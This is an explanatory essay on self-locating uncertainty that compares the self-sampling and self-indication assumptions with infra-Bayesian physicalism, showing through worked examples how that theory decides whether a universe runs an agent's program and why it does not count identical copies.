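# Copies, simulations and self-locating uncertainty in infra-Bayesian physicalism

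## What is the problem of not knowing which copy you are?

Self-locating uncertainty is uncertainty about who, where or when one is. Someone can know every fact about what the world contains and still not know which person in it she is. The problem is sharpest for copies. If a world contains several people, or several runs of one computer program, with the same memories and the same surroundings, none of them can find out by looking around which one it is. Philosophers disagree about what such a copy should believe, and about whether the number of copies is evidence for anything. The better-known approaches begin by counting the copies. Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), a mathematical theory of agency that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed in 2021, does not count identical copies. Its agent asks instead whether the universe runs its program, and on which inputs.

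Self-locating uncertainty is easy to confuse with ordinary ignorance. A woman in a windowless room may not know whether it is raining outside because she lacks a weather report. Even with a perfect weather map of the whole country, she still couldn't tell if she didn't know which town she was in. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) reserves the term for cases like the one with the map, where the uncertainty comes from not knowing one's location. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) cites the philosophers David Lewis and John Perry, both writing in 1979, for the general idea that we hold beliefs about our place in the world as well as about the world.

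### A coin and a hundred rooms

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she creates one person in a plain white room. If it lands tails, she creates a hundred people, each in an identical room. You know all this and wake in one of these rooms, but you can't tell which one from anything you see or remember. How confident should you be that the coin landed tails?

Joe Carlsmith opens *Learning from the fact that you exist* with a larger version of the same case, in which tails gives a million people. He separates your uncertainty about how the coin landed from your uncertainty about which person you are. A centred world, in his terms, is a possible world together with a location in it. In the original case, heads leaves one centred world open to you and tails leaves a hundred, so the puzzle is how to divide your belief among the 101.

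Ordinary probability theory does not settle this. A textbook experiment has an experimenter who exists before it starts and will still exist whatever the outcome. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, calls this experimenter the classical observer and notes that statisticians rarely need to mention the requirement because it nearly always holds. It fails in the white room because the number of people there depends on how the coin lands.

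### Two ways of counting

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from a set of observers in the actual world, called your reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Bostrom (2000), in *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, motivates the rule with a prison of a hundred cells, one person in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident that her cell is blue, and Bostrom adds that any other shared degree of belief would let a bookmaker take money from the prisoners as a group whatever happened. This holds even if the cells were not assigned by lottery and the prisoners have been in them since birth, because the argument depends on their ignorance rather than on how they were placed.

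In the prison the number of people is fixed. In the white rooms it is not, and SSA then works as follows. Before you take account of waking up, the fair coin gives tails a probability of 1/2. If the coin landed heads, everyone in existence is in a white room, so a random member of the class is certain to be in one. The same holds if it landed tails. (The person who tosses the coin does not count as an observer here.) Your evidence is equally likely on both outcomes, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, leaves you where you started:

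P(tails) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2.

You then spread the half that belongs to tails over its hundred rooms, 1/200 to each.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives a world more weight in proportion to the number of observers in it who could be you. Tails has a hundred such people and heads has one, so

P(tails) = (1/2 × 100) / (1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 1) = 100/101,

or about 99%. Each of the 101 centred worlds gets the same share. The clause "who could be you" matters, though popular summaries often lose it. If your jacket is red, then as Carlsmith stresses, any number of extra people in blue jackets makes no difference to SIA, since you know you are not one of them.

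Carlsmith states both rules in terms of n, the number of people in your situation in a given world, and r, the size of your reference class there. SSA multiplies the prior probability of the world by n/r, the fraction of the class that shares your evidence. SIA multiplies it by n. In the white rooms, n and r are both 1 on heads and both 100 on tails, so n/r is 1 either way and only SIA changes the odds of heads versus tails.

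The two camps disagree about whether your own existence is evidence that there are many people. Bostrom thinks that it mostly is not. He argues that you are a sample only from the people who actually exist, since nobody else can regard themselves as a sample, and so the sample's existence should not surprise you. Your existence is evidence only against theories on which there would probably have been no observers at all. Carlsmith finds this strange, because on SSA you were just as sure to exist on heads as on tails, although heads had room for only one person. He prefers to think of you as a particular possible person who might never have been created, and who had a hundred chances on tails but only one on heads. He admits that he does not much like this picture either, with its pool of possible people waiting for a body.

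Stuart Armstrong has a simpler defence of SIA. He writes that SIA is just the Bayesian update an outsider would make on learning that you exist, as long as your universe contains no exact duplicate of you. Suppose each newly created person has some tiny chance ε of being you in every detail. The chance that you exist is then ε on heads and almost 100ε on tails. The outsider should therefore multiply the odds of tails by almost a hundred, and SIA has you do the same.

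### Why neither rule has won

SSA depends on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose it. Suppose that in the example, heads also puts 99 chimpanzees in a jungle, whom the one person in a white room never meets. (This is Carlsmith's case, scaled up from ten.) If the reference class includes chimpanzees, a random member has a 1 in 100 chance of waking in a white room on heads and is certain to on tails, so SSA gives tails a probability of 100/101. If it excludes them, the probability is still 1/2. The choice changes the answer even though you know you are not a chimpanzee. Bostrom rules out stones and plants but leaves open borderline cases such as Neanderthals, superintelligent computers, and people who have never thought about SSA.

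Restricting the reference class to people with exactly your evidence also goes wrong. Suppose the coin produces ten people in white rooms whichever way it lands, but only one of them wears a red jacket on heads, while all ten do on tails. If you see that your jacket is red, that should favour tails by ten to one. But if the class contains only people who see red, everyone in it sees red on either outcome, so you learn nothing about the coin from your jacket.

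Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, think the worry is overblown. They imagine Alice, who was born in Wales and wants to use this fact to infer how the population of Wales compares with that of the United States. If she widens her class to include all of the United Kingdom and North America, the formula changes, but the apparent dependence on the class disappears once she rewrites the head-counts as proportions. They conclude that the choice of class makes no substantive difference provided the class is large enough for the question, and they leave the formal theory to later work. The argument works for Alice because her unknowns are proportions, but it is less helpful in the chimpanzee example, where the rules fix every number in advance and the two classes still give 1/2 and 100/101, unless "large enough" already means that the class includes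 the chimpanzees.

SIA avoids this problem because it doesn't use a reference class, but it favours populous worlds without limit. With a million people on tails, your confidence in heads falls to about one in a million. Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher applies this calculation to cosmology, telling physicists to cancel an experiment because the theory with more observers is already almost certainly true. Barlow observes that this type of reasoning, with some plausible extensions, leads to certainty that the universe is infinite before anyone has made any observations. Carlsmith, who favours SIA, concedes the point and calls it a problem.

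One might hope for a third rule that keeps what is attractive in both. Barlow proves that there is a limit to how far this can succeed, and the white rooms show why. Number the rooms on the outside, and let room 1 be the one with somebody in it on either outcome. Three principles look hard to refuse:

- If the coin landed tails, you are equally likely to be in any of the hundred rooms.
- The coin is fair, so on waking you should give tails a probability of 1/2.
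- If an outsider telephones room 1 and you pick up, the two of you have the same information and should agree about the coin.

The outsider learns nothing about the coin from the call, since someone would have answered in room 1 either way. She stays at 1/2, and by the third principle you should be at 1/2 as well. If your confidence in tails before the phone rings is p, your probability for "tails, and I am in room 1" is p/100, and your probability for "heads, and I am in room 1" is 1 − p. For you to be at 1/2 after the call, these must be equal, so p must be 100/101, which breaks the second principle. If p is 1/2 instead, as it is under SSA, you should be 100/101 confident of heads after the call, while the outsider, who has the same information, remains at 1/2, which breaks the third principle. The doomsday argument, in which we infer from our early place in human history that the end is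 likely to come sooner, has the same structure as this SSA reasoning. Barlow's general result is that no assignment of probabilities satisfies all three principles, together with a mild technical condition, unless the number of observers is fixed in advance.

### Acting without the probabilities

Some people respond that if the probability that you are one copy and not another is unclear, perhaps you can do without the number and ask only what to do. Betting odds don't recover the number, although they usually reveal a person's degrees of belief, because, as Barlow notes, it first has to be clear how each copy regards the gains and losses of the others. A bet on tails that is good value for someone who cares about the total winnings of all hundred people may be poor value for someone who cares only about her own.

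Armstrong also devised anthropic decision theory (ADT), which starts from this point. It is meant to find the best linked decision for all the copies without assigning any probability to being a particular one.

SSA and SIA, by contrast, both require such probabilities, and they share two assumptions that are easy to miss in the debate between them. They assume that each possible world contains a definite number of observers, and that "I" picks out exactly one of them, even where nothing distinguishes that one from the rest. Both assumptions seem harmless when the hundred are different people who wake in similar rooms, but less so when they are perfect copies of the person whom heads would have produced. Armstrong's restriction to universes without exact duplicates then matters a great deal. An outsider who hears that somebody with precisely your memories exists can infer nothing about the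 coin, because such a person was bound to exist either way. SIA still gives tails a probability of 100/101, but this now depends on treating the number of observers itself as evidence, and the outsider's update no longer supports it.

### The theory of Kosoy and Appel

IBP rejects the first assumption where copies are identical. Kosoy and Appel, who work on the mathematics of idealised agents, came to this through naturalised induction, the problem of how an agent can reason and learn about a world that contains it. Their 2021 post addressed that problem rather than thought experiments about coins and rooms.

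The usual models of an ideal agent avoid the problem. In AIXI, the best-known of them, the agent stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it. Kosoy and Appel call such models "cartesian", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Physics, however, describes a universe in which no observer has a privileged place. To use a physical theory, a cartesian agent must add bridge rules, which specify where in the universe it is and how, for example, a quantum wavefunction determines the pixel values of its camera. These rules make every hypothesis longer, and nothing in the framework relates them to what kind of thing the agent is. Kosoy and Appel remark that such an agent would initially find it about as plausible that it is a random clump of dust as that it is a robot. It would also take its own existence as given, so a theory like evolution could not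 become more plausible to it by explaining how it came to exist.

IBP removes the outside standpoint. Its agent identifies itself with a program, and its hypotheses are joint beliefs about the physical world and about what programs output. An operation called the bridge transform derives from such a hypothesis which computations the universe runs. "Infra-Bayesian" refers to the form of these beliefs. An agent that is smaller than its world cannot hold a complete description of it, so it may hold a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and judge each policy by the worst distribution in the set. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian. IBP ultimately evaluates policies, and in this respect it is closer to ADT than to SSA or SIA.

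In the case of the hundred rooms, such an agent cares whether its program runs on the input "a plain white room, and these memories". If the people on tails are exact copies of the person on heads, the program runs on that input whichever way the coin lands, and IBP gives no weight to the number of times it runs.

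## How does the theory find the agent inside a universe?

In the case of the white rooms, an IBP agent cares whether the universe runs its program on a certain input. A program is a mathematical object and a universe is made of matter, so the theory has to define what "runs" means. Kosoy and Appel wanted a definition that did not depend on someone declaring that a particular machine contains the program, and much of their formalism goes into providing one.

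### What a bridge rule costs

A conventional agent needs bridge rules to get from the laws of physics to the pixels of its camera, and more rules to translate its motor commands back into physics. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that physicists can offer a simple and elegant theory of quantum fields, but the translation is "something monstrous".

Length matters because agents like AIXI favour simple hypotheses. A hypothesis that takes n bits to write down gets a prior weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so every extra bit in the bridge rule halves the weight. Kosoy and Appel argue that a practical learner that needs a kilobyte-long rule can lose far more than the kilobyte or so of wrong predictions one might expect it to make before it knows where its camera is. In one of their examples, an agent has to enter an n-digit password and finds out only whether it was right.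 The password is short, but the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with n.

A different problem arises when a towel covers the agent's camera. "Every pixel is black" is a very short phrase in the language of pixels. The hypothesis that physics stays the same until every pixel is black, and that the fine-structure constant then doubles, is therefore barely longer than the ordinary one, so a conventional agent has to take it seriously. In the language of physics, the same event is a complicated arrangement of matter around an unremarkable object, and a law that mentioned it would be extremely long. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later exposition that also revises part of the theory, calls this the problem of privilege and gives it as the main reason for developing IBP.

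An IBP agent writes its hypotheses in whatever terms suit physics, without specifying its own location. To find itself, it searches the universe that a hypothesis describes for its own source code, which a program can obtain by a standard trick known as quining. If the code is running there on some input, the agent should expect to see that input.

### Programs and physics in one hypothesis

To make the search precise, Kosoy and Appel start with a finite set of programs. A computational universe is an assignment of an output to every program, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. If there is one program and it returns 0 or 1, Γ has two elements, and with ten such programs it has 1,024. At most one element assigns every program its correct output, and the agent doesn't know which. Some programs never halt and so have no correct output. Every element of Γ still assigns them one, which does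 no harm because no observation could contradict it.

The agent's source code, G, takes a history h of actions and observations and returns the next action. Each G(h) is a separate computation, so a computational universe determines, among other things, what the agent would do in every situation it could face.

Φ is the set of physical states, where each state is a whole history of the universe, not a snapshot. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one may describe the world in billiard balls and another in quantum fields. A physicalist hypothesis, written Θ, is a joint belief about Γ and Φ, so it can also describe how the two are related. For example, if you run a program on a laptop without knowing what it will print, you are uncertain about the program's output and about what the screen will show, but you are confident that the two will match.

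Filan asked Kosoy how much work it takes to specify such connections. This is a fair question, because specifying them may amount to specifying a bridge rule. She replied that the prior allows every possible connection and that the agent uses its evidence to narrow them down. Presumably a simple law of physics already implies how a computer's behaviour depends on the program loaded into it, so the agent need not specify that connection separately. This is plausible, but the 2021 post does not demonstrate it. Kosoy and Appel left defining a natural simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses to future work, so their claim that the agent avoids the added complexity of bridge rules rests on an informal argument.

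Θ can include Knightian uncertainty, so it is a set of probability distributions. This lets the agent commit itself on some matters and leave others entirely open. Strictly, the members of the set are what Kosoy and Appel call contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their weights may add up to less than 1. If a contribution is in the set, so is every smaller one. The agent evaluates a loss by its expected value under the worst member of the set.

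### When does a universe run a program?

Suppose the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. Kosoy takes the program G with the input "red room" and imagines two outputs, lifting the left hand and lifting the right. If the physical world would look completely different in the two cases, the universe is running the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room. If the world would look the same, the universe is not running the program on that input, or at least the agent can't be sure that it is. In intermediate cases, the two pictures of the world partly overlap.

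Kosoy and Appel formally represent the facts about programs that a physical state encodes as a subset α of Γ, which contains the computational universes that the state does not rule out. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* illustrates this with 7 × 9. If every computational universe in α gives 63, the computation is realised. If one gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing in the physical world can depend on the answer. For example, nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

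A subset can also record facts about several programs together. Suppose two programs each return 0 or 1, and a lamp lights up if and only if they return the same value. If the lamp is lit and nothing else depends on the programs, α consists of "both 0" and "both 1". The programs' agreement is then a physical fact, even though neither program is realised by itself.

The bridge transform takes a hypothesis Θ about pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x a physical state, and turns it into a belief Br(Θ) about triples (y, α, x). A contribution θ over such triples belongs to Br(Θ) exactly when it meets two conditions:

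- It gives weight only to triples in which y is a member of α.
- Take any function s from Γ to Γ. Replace y by s(y) in every triple, leaving α and x alone. Delete the triples in which s(y) is not a member of α, and then ignore α. What remains must belong to Θ.

The first condition requires the true computational universe to be among those that physics has not ruled out. The second condition expresses the test with the two hands mathematically. The function s changes the outputs of programs. If the physical state encodes no more than α, then replacing y with any other member of α should produce a situation that the agent already considers possible. If the result falls outside Θ, the physical state encodes more than α. Kosoy and Appel say that this intuition did not originally lead them to the definition, and that they justify the definition mostly by its mathematical properties.

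### One program and one coin

The definition is easier to follow in a case with a single program. Let a fair coin decide whether anyone switches on the machine that runs the agent. If the machine is on, it runs G on the input "red room", and the agent lifts its left or its right hand. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about which hand G returns, but it knows how the physical world would turn out in either case:

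| Physical state | Probability if G returns "left" | Probability if G returns "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Machine off | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Left hand raised | 1/2 | 0 |
| Right hand raised | 0 | 1/2 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Here it is

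½ × (0 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2.

The program is unrealised when α contains both "left" and "right". Let m be the weight that some member of the bridge transform gives to this case at one particular physical state. If the program is changed so that it always returns "left", all of m survives the deletion step, because "left" is in α. The result has to be consistent with the hypothesis, so m cannot exceed the probability of that physical state in the "left" column. By the same argument, m cannot exceed its probability in the "right" column. So m is at most 1/2 in the first row and 0 in each of the other rows, where one of the columns is zero. The probability that the agent does not exist is therefore at most 1/2.

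Proposition 2.6 of Kosoy and Appel is the general result. For one program with two possible outputs, and complete uncertainty about which it returns, the highest probability that the program is unrealised is

1 − d,

where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions over physical states. The proof, in the first appendix to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, uses the same tampering argument and then constructs a contribution that reaches the bound. If the two distributions have nothing in common, d is 1 and the program is certainly running.

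The level of detail in Φ affects this number. Suppose the machine is definitely on, but its motor is faulty and lifts the wrong hand one time in five. If Φ records only which hand went up, the two distributions are 80/20 and 20/80, the distance is 0.6, and the program may be unrealised with probability up to 0.4. If Φ also records the contents of the machine's memory, where the output leaves an unmistakable trace, the distance rises to 1. The agent's beliefs about the machine are the same in both cases, but the program's effect is easier to see in the more detailed description.

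### Why a single probability distribution will not do

If the agent held an ordinary probability distribution over outputs instead of using the sets, almost everything would count as running. Suppose the agent is certain that G returns "left" and that the machine is off. For α to contain "right" as well, the hypothesis would have to include the result of tampering with the program so that it returns "right". It does not, because it gives "right" no weight. So α contains only "left", and by the definition the universe is running G, although the machine is off.

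Giving each output a probability of exactly 1/2 helps very little. A full distribution in the bridge transform must then put half its weight on "left" and half on "right". If any of the "right" half came with an α that also contained "left", tampering could change that "right" to "left", and "left" would end up with more than half. The hypothesis does not permit that, so the program again counts as running. This argument does not cover contributions that add up to less than 1, so the collapse is not quite total. Under Knightian uncertainty, the probability of "left" may be anything from 0 to 1, so tampering with an output that makes no physical difference always gives another belief in the set.

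The agent needs the same freedom to make decisions. To evaluate lifting its right hand, it takes its beliefs and keeps only the contributions in which G returns "right". If it were already certain of "left", only the contribution with zero weight would remain, and its expected loss is zero, so an impossible action would look ideal.

If a hypothesis treats the output of some program as settled, the bridge transform counts that output as physically manifest. What the universe runs then seems to depend on what the agent believes, which is odd for a theory that is supposed to avoid privileging the observer. Kosoy and Appel's partial reply is that the agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned a fact about a program, its physical state encodes that fact. Another agent who knew this would agree that the fact is manifest. They present this as a possible sense in which realisation is objective,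 and suggest looking for a theorem that different physicalist agents must agree about it.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* adds that an agent can still have partial information about a computation nobody has run. For example, you may be sure, without simulating the exact reaction of every neuron, that you would dislike standing in a thunderstorm. Only a complete and exact answer requires the full computation.

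### From running programs to lived histories

An agent receives more than one input, so the theory has to join the separate computations G(h) into something like a single life. Suppose the universe runs G on "red room", and the agent lifts its left hand. A bell rings, the universe runs G on "red room, left hand, bell", and the agent lifts its right hand. Then the power fails permanently. The experienced histories are "red room, left hand" and "red room, left hand, bell, right hand".

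In general, a history that ends in an action is experienced, relative to y and α, if it meets these requirements:

- Every computational universe in α agrees that G returns the actions in the history, at each step including the last.
- The history is consistent with y as far as the agent's computer is concerned.

The computer in the second requirement is a device the agent can use to run programs and read their results. A history in which it displays a wrong result does not qualify. The first requirement implies that if a history is experienced, so is every earlier stage of it that ends in an action. A selfish agent's loss, which Kosoy and Appel call the physicalised loss, depends on the universe only through the set of experienced histories.

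Continuity in this sense is logical, not physical. Kosoy explained to Filan that an agent has not been interrupted if it goes to sleep and wakes up with its sequence of actions and observations continuing from the same point, whatever happened to the hardware in between.

A policy, π, assigns an action to every history. To evaluate it, the agent has to suppose that its program, G, behaves as π prescribes. The simplest option is to suppose this for every history. Kosoy and Appel reject that option because it makes the agent responsible for runs that start from memories of things that never happened, and an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. Their fair counterfactual requires G to follow π only at histories whose earlier steps the universe really ran, and in which the computer has worked correctly. The universe need not have run the current step. If the universe ran G on "red room"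 and the left hand went up, then π determines what G returns on "red room, left hand, bell", whether or not a bell ever rings. If somebody starts G directly on "red room, left hand, bell", and the universe never ran it on "red room", then π does not apply to that run, and the agent treats the run's output as an external fact.

They call this definition tentative. The one result in its favour was that the fair counterfactual depends only on what a policy does at histories it could reach, not on what it would do after actions it would never take. The definition is meant to make learning possible, but the post contains no theorem that physicalist agents do learn. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest hole in IBP.

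### How the agent scores a policy

The agent starts with a prior that gives hypothesis Θᵢ the weight ζᵢ, and it scores a policy in three steps. It applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately. Within each transform it keeps the contributions that are compatible with the fair counterfactual for π, and finds the one with the highest expected loss. It then averages these worst cases using the prior weights:

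Loss(π) = Σᵢ ζᵢ × (worst expected loss under Θᵢ, given π).

The best policy is the one with the lowest total. The loss may depend on what programs output and on which facts about them are physically manifest, but not directly on Φ, which differs between hypotheses.

Mixing the hypotheses before applying the transform could destroy information. Kosoy and Appel give an example with a program that returns 0 or 1 and a physical state that is also 0 or 1. Under one hypothesis the state equals the output, and under the other it is the opposite. Under both, the state encodes the output, so the program is realised. If the agent mixes the two hypotheses equally without tracking which is which, the agent may learn nothing about the program from the state. Applying the transform to each hypothesis separately avoids this.

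The agent never updates its beliefs. It chooses one policy in advance, covering every history it might encounter, and then carries it out. Evidence still affects what it does, as a small example shows. Suppose that under hypothesis A, which has a prior weight of 0.6, a fair coin decides whether the agent runs. Under hypothesis B, which has a prior weight of 0.4, the agent certainly runs. If it runs, it finds itself in a red room under either hypothesis and can lift one hand. Under A it sees a prize if it lifts its left hand, and under B if it lifts its right. Its loss is 0 if it sees the prize and 1 otherwise, including when it never runs.

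- A policy of lifting the left hand has a loss of 1/2 under A and 1 under B, for a total of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7.
- A policy of lifting the right hand has a loss of 1 under A and 0 under B, for a total of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

The agent should lift its right hand, even though A began as the more probable hypothesis. A contributes its prior weight times the probability that the universe runs the program on "red room", or 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, to the choice. B contributes 0.4. A Bayesian who conditioned on her program running on that input would have odds of 3 to 4 for A against B and make the same choice. The IBP agent never computes those odds. When it plans for a given history, it gives each hypothesis influence in proportion to its prior weight times the probability that the history is realised. If the hypotheses differ in how much is at stake, that also affects the choice. *Non-Monotonic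 Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes such an agent as optimising mainly for the hypotheses in which it has influence.

Choosing in advance also helps agents that don't reason as Bayesians. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent inside its own world, raises the concern that what such an agent does on Monday may work against what it does on Tuesday. An agent that chooses one policy for both days, and keeps to it, avoids this conflict.

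To check that their theory agrees with the conventional one in ordinary cases, Kosoy and Appel translated a conventional environment, one with a sharp boundary between agent and world, into a physicalist hypothesis. They proved that a policy's score then equals its ordinary worst-case expected loss, provided that nothing in the environment runs the agent on histories that do not occur. The theory differs from the conventional one when the agent has copies or simulations.

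### Why the agent can never be sure that a program is not running

The coin example put an upper limit of 1/2 on the probability that the agent does not exist, but no lower limit above zero. This is true of the bridge transform in general. Whenever the transform allows a set α of computational universes that physics has not ruled out, it also allows any smaller set that still contains the true one. A smaller α means that physics encodes more, so more programs may be running than the hypothesis requires. At the extreme, α contains only the true computational universe, and every program is running. The agent can therefore never be certain that a program is not running, although it can be certain that one is, as when the two distributions in Proposition 2.6 have nothing in common.

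Kosoy explains that any description of the world might turn out to be coarse. You can describe the same universe in terms of tennis balls, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields, and each finer description may reveal computations that the coarser one left out. This happened with the faulty motor, where adding the machine's memory to Φ showed that the program was definitely running. An agent that had used the coarse description to rule the program out would have had to reverse that conclusion. Kosoy and Appel want a finer description to rule possibilities out and never to add any, so they have to allow from the start for programs that nobody has found yet.

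This restricts what the agent can want. The agent judges a policy by its worst case, and if it dislikes a program, the worst case includes that program running whatever policy it chooses. Only preferences for more programs running affect its choices. Kosoy calls this restriction, the monotonicity principle, the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework.

The later paper *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction. It renames the original operation the liberal bridge transform and introduces a conservative one, built from the members of the original in which physics encodes as little as possible. In the coin example, every full distribution in the conservative transform gives non-existence a probability of exactly 1/2, and if the machine were certain to be off, the agent could be sure that the program was not running. The drawback is that learning more can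 reopen a possibility. In an example with a single physical state and two computational universes, 1 and 2, an agent that knows nothing about how they are related concludes, under the conservative transform, that physics has no connection with the programs. If it then learns that 1 is correct, that fact is physically manifest under the transform, which the agent had previously ruled out.

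## Does it matter how many identical copies exist?

In the white-room example, SIA gives tails a hundred times the weight of heads because a hundred people could be you if the coin lands tails. Filan asked Kosoy about a smaller case, where one universe contains one person just like him and another contains ten. He thought IBP would weight the two equally, because all that counts in IBP is whether the physical world depends on what the agent's program returns. Kosoy agreed. She thinks it makes no difference whether the universe runs one copy of you on a given input or eighty, and that the number is "not even a well-defined thing". In her view, all that matters is whether you exist, or the probability the hypothesis gives to your existing.

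### From two servers to thicker wires

Kosoy's first example was the question of whether a computer with thicker wires contains more copies of the AI running on it. When Filan asked her to explain, she started with an easier case, in which the same AI runs on two servers in different rooms. Most people would call that two copies. If the servers are moved into the same room, there are presumably still two, since moving a server shouldn't destroy a copy. The next case is a single computer that calculates every byte twice, to guard against random errors from cosmic rays. The same calculations still happen twice, but in one machine. If that counts as two copies, it is hard to see why doubling the thickness of the wires shouldn't also give two.

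The argument relies on there being no natural place to stop, which alone doesn't show that copies can't be counted. There is no exact point at which a hill becomes a mountain, but Everest and Kilimanjaro are still two mountains. Someone could hold that the servers in separate rooms are clearly two copies, the computer with thick wires is clearly one, and the redundant computer is a borderline case. But a theory that multiplies anything by the number of copies needs a number even in borderline cases. IBP avoids this problem because the bridge transform never uses the number of copies.

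### What a second copy does to the mathematics

Proposition 2.11 in Kosoy and Appel's 2021 post makes this precise, although they don't apply it to copies. It compares a coarse description of the physical world with a finer one. If you can fill in the extra detail from the coarse description alone, without evaluating any more programs, then both descriptions lead to the same beliefs about what programs output and which facts about them are physically manifest.

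In the example where a coin switches on a machine that then raises its left or right hand, we can add a second machine in the next room, on the same switch, that runs the same program on the same input. The coarse states are "off", "left" and "right", and the finer ones are "both off", "both left" and "both right". Each coarse state determines the corresponding finer one, so the duplicate in effect only renames the states, and the proposition applies. The total variation distance between the two possible outputs is still 1/2, and the probability that the program is not running is still at most 1/2. A thousand machines would give the same result.

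The agent's loss and its fair counterfactual depend only on program outputs and the manifest facts. Every policy therefore has the same expected loss under two hypotheses that differ only in the number of copies. The number could still affect the prior if a world with more copies takes longer to describe, but infra-Bayesian physicalism does not multiply a world's weight by the number of copies in it.

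The extra detail can also involve chance. Suppose one machine certainly runs the program, and a fair coin decides whether 99 others also run it on the same input. The coarse state includes only the first machine's raised hand, and the finer state adds the coin and the other 99 machines. The coin doesn't depend on the program, so the proposition applies again. The white rooms with perfect copies fit this case, as long as all the copies stay on the same history.

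Strangely, this argument doesn't require the second machine to run the program. A photograph of the first machine's raised hand would work equally well, because it also depends on the output. If the physical description records only outputs, a hypothesis can't distinguish a machine that calculates the answer from one that copies it. A more detailed description could show the intermediate steps, but an exact duplicate would only repeat steps that the first machine had already made manifest.

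### When another copy does help

Exact duplicates add nothing because the second contains no information the first lacks. Suppose instead that two servers each have an independent 1/2 chance of working, and leave no trace if they fail. With one server, the distance between the two possible outputs is 1/2. With two, the only outcome that both outputs could produce is a double failure, which has probability 1/4, so the distance rises to 3/4. You can't infer the second server's state from the first's, because the second may show the output when the first has failed.

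Noisy records have a similar effect. Suppose the program certainly runs, but the physical description contains only records of its output, each of which is wrong with probability 1/4. With one record, the two distributions are 75/25 and 25/75, and the distance is 1/2. With three independent records, count how many show "left":

| Records showing "left" | Probability if the output is "left" | Probability if the output is "right" |
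|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27/64 | 1/64 |
| 2 | 27/64 | 9/64 |
| 1 | 9/64 | 27/64 |
| 0 | 1/64 | 27/64 |

The distance is ½ × (26 + 18 + 18 + 26)/64 = 44/64. By Proposition 2.6, the highest probability that the program is not running falls from 0.5 to 20/64, or about 0.31. With five records it is about 0.21. Two records are no better than one, because the cases in which they disagree, and so give no information, exactly offset the extra confidence when they agree.

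More records make the agent more certain that its program runs, but they don't give a running program more weight. The distance can never exceed 1, so even a million noisy records can at most double the 1/2 that a single record gives, whereas SIA has no such limit. The advantage of extra records also disappears if the physical description includes the machine's memory, as in the case of the faulty motor, because you could then fill in the noisy records from the memory, which is a clean record.

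### Which copies the 2021 post counts

Kosoy's answer to Filan seems to conflict with the 2021 post, which says that a hypothesis may contain no copies of the agent, one copy or several, or may leave their number uncertain. The two are consistent if the post's number of copies is the number of different histories. Kosoy and Appel associate separate copies with histories that contradict each other, and they say that a copy's life has ended when no experienced history continues its own. Kosoy also told Filan that if the universe runs you on both "red room" and "green room", there are in this sense two copies of you. Her denial applies to repeated runs within one of those branches. A selfish agent's loss depends on a set of experienced histories, and a set contains each member only once.

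Another remark in the post supports this reading. Kosoy and Appel expect hypotheses with too many copies to have little influence on the agent's choice, because everything happens whatever the agent does. That makes sense if the copies between them live through nearly every possible history, but not if they are a million identical runs, which would all do whatever the policy prescribed.

### Where would a second mind begin?

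In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He defends the first view, which he calls Duplication, against the second, Unification. Under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so pain would be no reason not to make the copy. Bostrom finds this implausible. He adds that if the universe is infinite, which he thinks quite likely, every possible human brain state already exists somewhere, so under Unification nobody could cause any pain or pleasure. If some brain states were unique, your brain might produce experience only while it was in one of them, perhaps from 10:32 to 10:34 tonight.

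IBP is a theory of decisions and has no account of experience. But Bostrom explains what the question means partly by its ethical consequences, and an agent that ignores repeated runs behaves as if Unification were true. If such an agent were certain that every history occurs whatever it does, it would have no reason to prefer one policy to another. It avoids this paralysis only because its prior also contains hypotheses in which its choice makes a difference.

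Bostrom also has an answer to Kosoy's question about where the boundary lies. He imagines a computer that runs a mind, and splits each of its wires lengthwise in three steps. He draws an imaginary plane along the wire, which no current happens to cross, slides a thin sheet of insulation into the plane, then pulls the two halves far apart. Drawing a plane can't create a mind, and neither can moving two halves that already work independently, so the second mind must appear when the insulation goes in. The insulation doesn't alter the current that actually flows, but it removes a dependence between the halves. Without it, if something blocked the upper half, current would flow around the obstacle through the lower half.

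By this test, a computer with thick wires is one copy, and two servers are two copies wherever they are. Bostrom discusses a circuit much like Kosoy's redundant computer, in which every basic component is doubled and the outputs of each pair are merged before the next step. He counts it as one mind because the doubled parts run separately for far too short a time to support an experience. If they run separately for longer, parts of the experience begin to occur twice. He thinks the number of experiences may be a fraction if the separation or the components are unreliable. A system could produce 0.85 of a mind, whose pain would feel exactly like a whole mind's, but there would be less of it.

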